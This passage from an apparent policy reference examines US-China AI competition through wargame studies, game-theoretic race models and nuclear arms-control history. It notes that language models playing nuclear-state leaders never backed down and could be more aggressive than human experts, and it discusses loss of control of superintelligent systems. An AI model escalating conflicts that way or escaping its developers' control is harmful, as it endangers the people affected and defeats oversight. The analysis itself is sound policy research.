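Researchers can repeat a game many more times with language models than with human players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the heads of nuclear-armed states. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, as the spiral model predicts. But no model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even when losing, so the games provide little evidence of how a rival would respond to a real concession.

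It is also doubtful that language models behave like people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions.

Players in such crisis games decide whether to fight, which is a very different decision from whether to require an audit. Western players also often play the role of China, and those games show how the players imagine Beijing would react. These studies can help identify ways an agreement might break down, but they can't establish how likely China is to reciprocate American restraint.

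### Whether AI competition is an arms race at all

All these models assume that each side reacts to the other. Some critics say that the United States and China aren't in an arms race, or in any race. Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race had a finish line on the Moon and AI has none. This shows that "race" is a misleading word, but it doesn't distinguish AI from weapons. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's observation that arms races have no finish line either.

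Scott Alexander makes a stronger objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he argues that getting a technology first usually doesn't change the balance of power. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but every developed country has it and none gained a lasting advantage over the others. He says nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, while a country two years behind in AI just has slightly worse AI. Alexander makes an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that a short lead becomes overwhelming. In that case, he argues, the winner would have no time to correct a faulty system before it became far more powerful. The people who expect a decisive AI race therefore have the most reason to worry about safety.

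A technology could eventually spread everywhere and still give one army a large advantage for three years, which would matter if a war over Taiwan began in that time. Alexander allows that AI might tip "a badly timed war" but treats this as a minor exception.

A better test is whether each country builds AI mainly because its rival does. Transformer reports that the Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not gathered its computing power into one large project. American companies also build AI to win customers and beat each other.

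If both countries are following mainly domestic plans, *k* and *l* in Richardson's equations are close to zero. With the other numbers from the first example, each country would settle at 20 whatever the other did. Premise 2 would then be true, but American restraint would neither slow China down nor speed it up, and the United States would have to judge its rules by their effects at home.

An American slowdown would probably have some effect on China's pace, because Chinese developers copy what American ones achieve. If they take much of their direction from American breakthroughs, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI's first reasoning model, a slowdown would give them less to copy and could slow them down even if nobody in Beijing wanted to cooperate. The effect would weaken as Chinese developers came closer to the frontier and had to develop new methods themselves.

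Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race could create one. If American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have reason to fear that dominance and invest more in AI. Americans can then point to that investment as proof that they were right to race.

### Who promoted the race story

American companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since well before ChatGPT. In April 2018, a press photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a congressional hearing. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, the notes included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021, twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to technology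 companies.

The same argument later appeared in campaigns about AI. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China in 2025. Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch.

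Alexandr Wang also gained from the story. His former company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In January 2025 he told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year he co-wrote the paper warning that a sprint for superintelligence would invite sabotage.

This record shows that many promoters had something to gain, but not that they were wrong or insincere. Officials in the Biden administration also came to believe that the first country to build human-level AI might dominate permanently, and restricted chip sales for that reason. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

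People use the race with China to defend opposing policies, which is another reason to be cautious about the argument. Anthropic has cited the race to argue for withholding advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies can believe that the race is real and still disagree about what it requires, so someone who cites it against a safety rule has yet to show that the rule would make the United States lose its lead.

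## What models of a technology race predict about safety

A safety rule can make a country lose its lead only if following the rule takes time that a rival uses to catch up. Richardson's equations can't show when that happens, because they track how much each country builds but not how carefully. Since 2013, philosophers and economists have built models in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. None can predict what China will do, but they show which assumptions make a one-sided rule backfire and which make it worthwhile.

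Nearly all of these models assume that safety precautions slow development, so their predictions of danger apply to a particular rule only to the extent that premise 3 is true of it.

### How a narrow lead makes the winner reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

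A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can make up the gap only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

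- It can undercut the leader and win, which is worth just under *s* − *D*, the probability that its own AI will work.
- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the probability that the leader's AI will work times the value of that success to the follower.

The follower does better by undercutting the leader when *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, because the follower would overtake it at any higher level and a lower level would add unnecessary risk. When *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

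With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4 and cuts the risk to 60%. Doubling the gap to 0.4 instead has the same effect.

This result supports building a large lead and using it to work on safety, but only if the best team is also well ahead of its nearest domestic competitor.

### A safety floor for the leader alone

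Armstrong and colleagues don't include a regulator. The calculation in this subsection adds one to their model and isn't in their paper.

If the gap stays at 0.2 and the enmity at 1, but the leader's government requires a safety level of at least 0.5 while the follower's government requires nothing, the follower will choose the highest safety level that still wins, just under 0.3. The risk of disaster falls from 80% to about 70%, but the leader loses the race. Since the leader considers the follower's success as bad as a disaster, its expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.

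Other floors give different results.

| Safety floor | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.1 | About 90% |
| 0.5 for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| 0.5 for both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

A safety floor that binds only the leader is the worst choice when it is set between 0.2 and 0.4. It is strict enough to make the leader lose, but the follower still has to cut nearly all its precautions to win. A floor of 0.5 for both works much better, because the follower can no longer go below it and the leader can raise its own safety level to 0.7 and still finish first.

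Whether the one-sided rule hurts the leader depends on the gap. With a gap of 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without any law, so the floor would change nothing. This is premise 4 in mathematical form: a rule endangers the lead only when it requires more safety than the leader would choose anyway.

Less enmity doesn't necessarily make the one-sided rule safer. At an enmity of 0.5, the unregulated leader would choose a safety level of 0.4. With the floor in place, the follower gets a payoff of almost 0.3 by undercutting and 0.25 by letting the leader win. It therefore undercuts, and the risk rises from 60% to about 70%.

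The model also assumes that every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. If the law instead made the leader adopt precautions that raised its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5 without slowing it down, the leader would still win, and the risk would fall to 50%. Better containment of test agents might be such a precaution if engineers could build it alongside their other work.

### When a rule for everyone helps

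*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) argues that even a rule that binds every competitor can do harm. In its model, companies race for a large prize that takes a fixed number of rounds to reach at normal speed. A careful company moves at that speed and pays a small cost each round. A careless one moves faster, say 1.5 times as fast, but has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned. Over time, companies copy those that did better.

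In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything companies earn on the way. Two careful companies finish together and share the prize. Two careless companies also share it and finish 1.5 times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of losing its share. On average, each careless company therefore earns 1.5(1 − *p*) times as much per round as it would if both were careful. If *p* is below 33%, both are better off being careless.

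But companies don't choose as a pair. A careless company that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If a company is equally likely to meet either kind, a careful company gets half the prize or nothing, while a careless one gets all of it or half. Carelessness then earns 3 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much as care, which is more until *p* reaches 78%. These two thresholds divide short races into three ranges:

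- Below 33%, companies are careless and gain from it, so a safety rule makes them worse off.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. A rule helps here.
- Above 78%, carelessness is so dangerous that companies avoid it without a rule.

At a risk of 60%, for example, two careless companies each earn only 60% of what two careful ones would. Carelessness still spreads, because careless companies earn on average 1.8 times as much as careful ones.

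In the lowest risk range, the harm is lost income for the competitors. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff of the companies in the race. Their results hold when a disaster also hurts the other companies, but the measure leaves out harm to bystanders. If a 20% risk threatened people who had no share in the prize, a rule could be worth having even if it left every developer worse off.

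The length of the race also matters. In a long race, companies depend mainly on what they earn each round, and careful ones usually do better. Han and colleagues find that more risk-taking would even be beneficial in some long races. Anyone who applies their model to AI must first decide whether a huge prize is close, which is the question in dispute in premise 5.

The model includes a simple form of enforcement, in which a careless company that gets caught earns nothing that round. In a short race this penalty has almost no effect, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. The fines in the New York and Illinois laws may have the same weakness if companies believe they are close to superintelligence.

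A law that binds only one company forces it to stay careful even if its rival does not, and in a short race the careful company loses. The argument for regulation in the middle range therefore supports only rules that bind both companies. For American and Chinese companies, that would require an agreement or similar laws in both countries.

### When winning is too dangerous to want

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept premise 5 in its strongest form and argue that it is a reason not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They then describe three dangers that the winner would have to overcome: a rival might attack before the project was finished, the developer might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled it could overpower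 the rest of their own country, ending the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

Much like Scott Alexander, they argue that only a sudden jump in ability would give the winner a decisive advantage, and that such a jump would leave the least time to learn how to control the new system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth. In the trust dilemma at the start of this reference, the threshold was one half. The worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each country needs in the other. This is why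 Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

The low threshold depends on the assumed payoffs, though. A president who thinks that engineers will keep control and that Beijing won't attack might value winning alone at 12, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders may also ignore the third danger, because concentrated power threatens citizens but can appeal to the person who would hold it.

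The paper also contains a good argument against holding back alone. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers China building superintelligence as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build. It would hold back if inspectors could reduce the 20% to 5%. American safety rules would change the choice only if they made Chinese leaders less likely to build. If the rules lowered the 10%, they could strengthen the case for building.

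### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The models so far suggest that a careful leader loses or needs an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions in which the leader gains by being careful even though its rival keeps racing. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both countries. A pausing country causes no catastrophe but is less likely to win.

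The model has four possible outcomes:

- In *Preemption*, both countries race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, the two countries are in a trust dilemma.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause in their own interest.
- In *Subversion*, the country ahead pauses while the one behind races.

The outcome depends largely on how much harm a catastrophe would do relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. The formulas in the paper's appendix give exact thresholds. Suppose the winner takes everything, the two countries are level, and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). Both countries then race if the harm is below about 1.6, face a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause whatever the other does if it is above 8.9.

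Now give one country a lead of 0.2, which means that it wins 88% of the time if both behave in the same way. Subversion is then the outcome whenever a catastrophe costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. At a cost of 2, the choices look like this:

| | If it pauses | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff while the laggard races | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Laggard's expected payoff while the leader pauses | 0.12 | 0.21 |

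The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, while the laggard races because it has no other real chance of winning. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the total risk of catastrophe also falls, from 15% if both raced to about 6%. Premise 2 is true in this example because the laggard doesn't follow, yet the leader is still better off holding back.

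This is the most direct support for one-sided restraint in any of these models, but the "pause" resembles slower and more careful development, since a country that had stopped developing AI couldn't win 62% of the time. The option therefore fits firm oversight better than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues favor. They also assume that a careful winner runs no risk. If careful development still carried a substantial risk, the leader would gain less by choosing it.

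Roussel and colleagues find that restraint becomes easier when winning matters less. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which two evenly matched countries could sustain a mutual pause drops from about 1.6 to 0.8. They cite similar conclusions by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whose *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) examines how incomplete knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. According to both papers, competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. That gives American supporters of oversight a reason to act while the US lead is still large.

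The paper's claim that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is weaker. The evidence includes Biden's 2023 executive order and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024, but Trump has since rescinded the order. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

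### When competitors slow down without an agreement

Amodei's call for pacing prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to examine, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether companies would ever slow down for selfish reasons. In their model, two companies can each choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger as long as the better of the two companies' AI models stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time.

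A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose both companies start with equal capability, exactly at the limit of what is safe. If they both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing is better for them both only if this extra profit growth is larger than the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen).

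If a company's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the company whether or not it races too, so racing gains it the full (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, these two expressions equal 0.5 and 1, and the hazard falls into one of three ranges.

| Hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race, and they can't sustain pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
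| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

The middle range resembles a trust dilemma. Both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Because the loss is only about 1.5%, a company that thought its rival might respond could reasonably risk slowing down.

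When the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The danger depends on the most capable model in existence, so a rival that is behind can't raise it until it catches up. This supports slowing down unilaterally for as long as the lead lasts.

But the leader loses its lead in the pacing equilibrium. The company that is behind races until it draws level, and the two keep pace with safety research only after that. The United States would have to accept China as its equal in AI. If safety research is very far behind, the leader doesn't slow down at all, because waiting would take too long.

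Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, racing would be the only equilibrium at *g* = 0.5, but constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at *g* = 0.8. The United States could fund this research without China's consent.

If rivalry is bitter enough to raise *β* to 1.9, so that each company loses almost as much from its rival's progress as it gains from its own, the lower cutoff falls to 0.05 and the upper one stays at 1. The companies then gain almost nothing by racing together, so both pacing and a destructive race are possible over a much wider range. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, enmity always makes the outcome more dangerous.

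The two models differ mainly in whether developers can learn by waiting. In the older one, each team chooses a safety level once and learns nothing from a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge grows while the companies wait. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe had already studied a race in which waiting lets competitors learn more about a risky technology, in their 2022 working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*. If waiting does produce knowledge, the leader can use its lead to learn, and a rule that slows the leader has a benefit to weigh against the lost speed. A rule that delayed developers with paperwork would slow them without that benefit.

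Fudenberg and Koh write about companies and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. Governments consider more than profits. They would also count the deaths a disaster caused, which makes pacing more attractive, but they might value dominance for its own sake, which makes pacing less attractive.

### Whether rivals should see each other's work

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a competitor may not notice for months that one of them has stopped pacing its development. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay in detection to their model. During the delay, a company that secretly races builds a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

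In an example with a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the original values of *α*, *β* and *g*, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company. Cheating is worth about 0.34 if the rival notices at once, so neither company cheats. If the rival notices only after one unit of time (the time a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability), cheating is worth 0.41 and pacing collapses. The two are worth the same at a lag of about 0.6. Secrecy matters most at intermediate hazards like this one. When the hazard is low enough, pacing fails even without a lag, and when it is high enough, pacing survives any lag.

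Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. They draw each team's capability at random from a fixed range and calculate the average risk. With two fully hostile teams and a range from 0 to 1, the risk is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and about 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. The risk is higher in the second case because teams that discover they are nearly tied cut almost all their precautions, while teams that don't know any capabilities choose a moderate level of safety.

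The difference comes from what competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use it only to decide how reckless to be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and fear of that response keeps both slow. Real developers can respond, so the newer model is the better guide to a slowdown that both sides want. The older model shows the danger in the last stage of a race, when there may be no time left to react.

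Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. This would work only if competitors learned what the evaluators found. New York's quarterly summaries of risks from internal models go to state officials, so they would help a regulator but wouldn't by themselves reassure a rival company, let alone the Chinese government.

### Why a worse disaster might deter nobody

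Roussel and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Koh, find that greater danger encourages restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it has no such effect once a race is under way. He models two countries that are each about to deploy human-level AI. The first to deploy takes the prize if the system is safe, but both countries suffer equally if it isn't.

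Suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 8, and there is an 80% chance that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, each country loses 100. A country that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8, or −12. A country that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but shares the danger, so it can expect −20. Deploying first is therefore better by 8, even though the expected result is a loss.

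If the disaster is ten times worse, the first country to deploy can expect −192 and the other −200, so deploying first is still better by 8. Both countries lose the same amount from the disaster, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. With these numbers, a country will deploy if the prize is worth more than 10, but the expected payoff from deploying is positive only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

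The result depends on what each country thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. If neither deployed, each would get 0, much better than −12. A country that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, so the suicide region looks like a trust dilemma in which each side already expects the other to deploy. Tan partly acknowledges this when he contrasts his paper with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control would exceed the first mover's gain.

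Two other assumptions matter. The first is that waiting doesn't make the world safer. Tan lets safety improve with research time, but he compares the two countries at the same moment, when their systems are equally dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that waits keeps the danger down until its rival catches up. The second assumption is that the loser gets nothing. If the loser received about 42% of the prize in this example, neither country would deploy until the prize reached 60, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two countries together.

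Tan's model also helps explain why premise 1 is so powerful in the American debate. Suppose American officials believe that their system has an 80% chance of being safe and a Chinese one only 75%. They would then deploy for a prize as small as 3.75, instead of 10, because deploying first seems to protect everyone. If the harm from a disaster were 160 instead of 100, they would deploy even for no prize. Believing that a rival is careless therefore makes racing more attractive, and the effect is stronger when the potential disaster is worse. If each country believes that the other's system is less safe, at least one of them is wrong.

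Tan proposes making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system. This cost would fall only on the country that deploys, so it wouldn't cancel out. But if only the United States imposed it, the American threshold would rise while China's stayed at 10, and China would deploy first. Tan also expects inspections to slow a race while both countries are far from deployment, but to speed it up sharply when one of them gets close.

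He predicts that smaller accidents won't slow anyone down, because they leave the prize intact. The break-ins of July 2026 are a partial counterexample, since OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. But the pause was too short to show what a company would do if it believed its rival was about to win.

### What the models imply for a rule on one side

None of these six papers analyzes a safety law that binds only one country's developers, so the last column below is an inference from how each model works.

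| Model | Main assumptions | Implication for one-sided oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Competitors choose once; safety costs speed; the better score always wins | Harmless if the lead already pays for the required safety; otherwise the leader loses, and a mild rule can raise the risk |
| Han and colleagues | Companies copy what succeeds; careless ones are faster but may lose everything | In a short race, careful companies lose to careless foreign ones; common rules help when the risk is moderate |
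| Katzke and Futerman | Superintelligence gives decisive power; a race is worse for both countries than mutual restraint | Helps mainly if it makes the rival expect restraint; an agreement needs only imperfect verification |
| Roussel and colleagues | Racing carries a 15% risk; a careful country can still win | Can benefit a clear leader even if the laggard races, provided a catastrophe is costly enough |
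| Fudenberg and Koh | Safety knowledge grows with time; competitors see and answer each other's moves | Pays for a leader when the danger is high, but the rival catches up; transparency rules make pacing easier to sustain |
| Tan | The rival will deploy if one waits; both suffer equally from a disaster; the winner takes all | A rule that raises the cost of deploying lets the rival go first; greater danger doesn't change this |

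## What nuclear history shows

Models of a technology race depend on assumptions about how rivals behave. Nuclear history records how two hostile powers behaved over four decades with a technology that each thought could decide a war.

Nuclear history includes treaties that limit weapons, which are relevant to how fast countries develop AI, and safety rules for a country's own weapons and reactors, which are more like AI oversight. A government can put locks on its warheads without reducing their number.

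### Racing a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Refugee physicists' fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first led to the American project. In 1942, as the United States committed itself to building a bomb, German army officials concluded that their own scientists couldn't finish one in time to affect the war. The German physicists kept working on a small reactor, but it never sustained a chain reaction.

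In late 1944, an American intelligence team found evidence in papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb. The American bomb project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, resigned when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason.

The hurry also affected safety. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor under the stands of a Chicago football field, because a labor dispute had delayed the building planned for it outside the city. The reactor had no radiation shield.

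This case supports people who suspect that the United States is racing a Chinese superintelligence project that may not exist. It also suggests that a government should decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down, because by 1944 the American bomb project had become hard to stop. But it doesn't show that starting the project was a mistake, since in 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and being wrong would have been disastrous. Americans today also know more about their rival than they did about Germany, because they can test the models that Chinese companies release.

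Most nuclear danger comes from using a finished weapon, whereas an AI system can do damage while its developers are still testing it. The bomb project did face one danger of that kind. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy too fast for the reaction to spread. They could settle the question with known physics before the first test, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the risk of losing control of a system.

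### The missile gap

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Two months later, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets were giving their missile program extremely high priority. In a declassified essay, the CIA (1975) blames the long dispute that followed on a huge "information gap". John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960.

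The estimates below are for Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready on their launchers in mid-1961, except for the two from September 1961, which are for roughly that month.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
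| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |

The 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September figures are in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Even 10 was probably too high, since histories of the Soviet missile force usually count four launch pads at the Plesetsk base and at most two more at the Tyuratam test site. The CIA's forecast was therefore at least 25 times the true number.

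The errors partly reflected the interests of those involved. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure for Soviet missiles. It still estimated about 50 after the other services had accepted a far lower number on the basis of satellite photographs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. Chinese AI companies likewise have commercial reasons to exaggerate, and American companies gain when US officials believe the exaggerations.

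The low Soviet missile count in 1961 is good evidence against making policy on an unverified claim that a rival is ahead, but it doesn't show that the rival will stay behind. American officials later planned a force of a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up as well. A later estimate from the Office of the Historian put the Soviet force at 205–235 launchers by mid-1964. Soviet planners had chosen to build few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design, so the low count was a poor guide to their ambitions.

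Analysts could correct the missile estimate because satellites can photograph launch sites, which are large and fixed, but an unreleased AI model has nothing comparable to photograph.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, expecting it too late. A CIA report of 20 September 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks before the report, with the help of designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had stolen from Los Alamos. The theft supports strict security for model weights, and the wrong estimate is a reason not to assume that the American lead in AI is safe.

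The four-year American monopoly on the bomb brought no lasting dominance, which counts against premise 5. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and it chose not to attack the Soviet Union while it was trying to catch up. The owner of a superintelligence that could improve itself and disable a rival's computers without killing anyone might be more tempted to attack.

### Baruch's offer

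In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining. It would inspect all countries, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the controls worked.

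Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with every country banning and destroying its bombs before governments discussed controls. Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's proposal with no way to check that Stalin had done the same. Baruch's plan failed in the Security Council.

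The Baruch Plan might have failed even if its steps had come in a different order. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined to have a bomb of his own. This reading of the history best supports David Sacks, who doubts that China would honor a pause. But Stalin also had some reason to doubt the United States, which was testing bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 while its diplomats were proposing to abolish them.

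The Baruch Plan is relevant to AI treaties that would freeze development while one country leads, because they would leave China behind, a position Stalin rejected for the Soviet Union. It has little bearing on oversight at home. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act the same summer, putting American nuclear work under a civilian commission without waiting for an agreement with Moscow.

### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

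In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little. The United States and Britain agreed to stop when negotiations opened that autumn. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, though they had no treaty and no inspectors. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but it didn't.

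The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing the decision. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Its engineers must have prepared for much of this series during the moratorium. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a new series of atmospheric tests.

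This is the best nuclear evidence that a rival can exploit a pause. The rival gained by preparing in secret, and its lead was equal to the time the other side needed to respond. An American AI company that paused but kept its staff, chips and plans ready would lose less than one that sent everyone home.

The betrayal did not end cooperation. On 21 November 1961, less than three weeks after its tests ended, the Soviet Union agreed to resume the test-ban talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, a small public step that invited a response, much as Osgood had recommended. Two months later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

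The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they couldn't agree on how to check them. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to tell small explosions from earthquakes, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Each country could detect the other's tests above ground and underwater from outside its borders, by collecting radioactive dust and recording sound and shock waves.

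The treaty reduced fallout but barely slowed weapons development, since the United States carried out most of its roughly one thousand tests after signing it. Supporters of AI pacing can conclude from this that rivals can agree to limit activities they can already detect. However, instruments that can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away cannot detect an AI training run.

### What the 1972 agreements counted

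In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit long-range missiles and the defenses against them. One agreement froze ICBM launchers for five years at the number each country had or was building, 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A separate treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites.

Neither agreement let inspectors visit the other country. Each government monitored the other with its own satellites and radars, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide weapons from it. A joint commission met in private to discuss anything suspicious. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile-defense treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials admitted the violation six years later. Verification worked in this case, but the radar was the size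 of a large building and took years to build.

The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. The agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States had already begun to fit three of them on a single Minuteman missile. The Soviet Union followed. Competition moved from launchers to warheads, and both countries ended the decade with far more warheads than they had in 1972.

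Developers could get around a limit on chips or training compute in the same way, by using better algorithms. This would probably be easier than it was with missiles, because a missile is of little use without a launcher, while a better algorithm gets more out of every permitted chip. The two governments also owned all the weapons they were counting, while limits on AI would have to bind private companies.

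### Goldsboro

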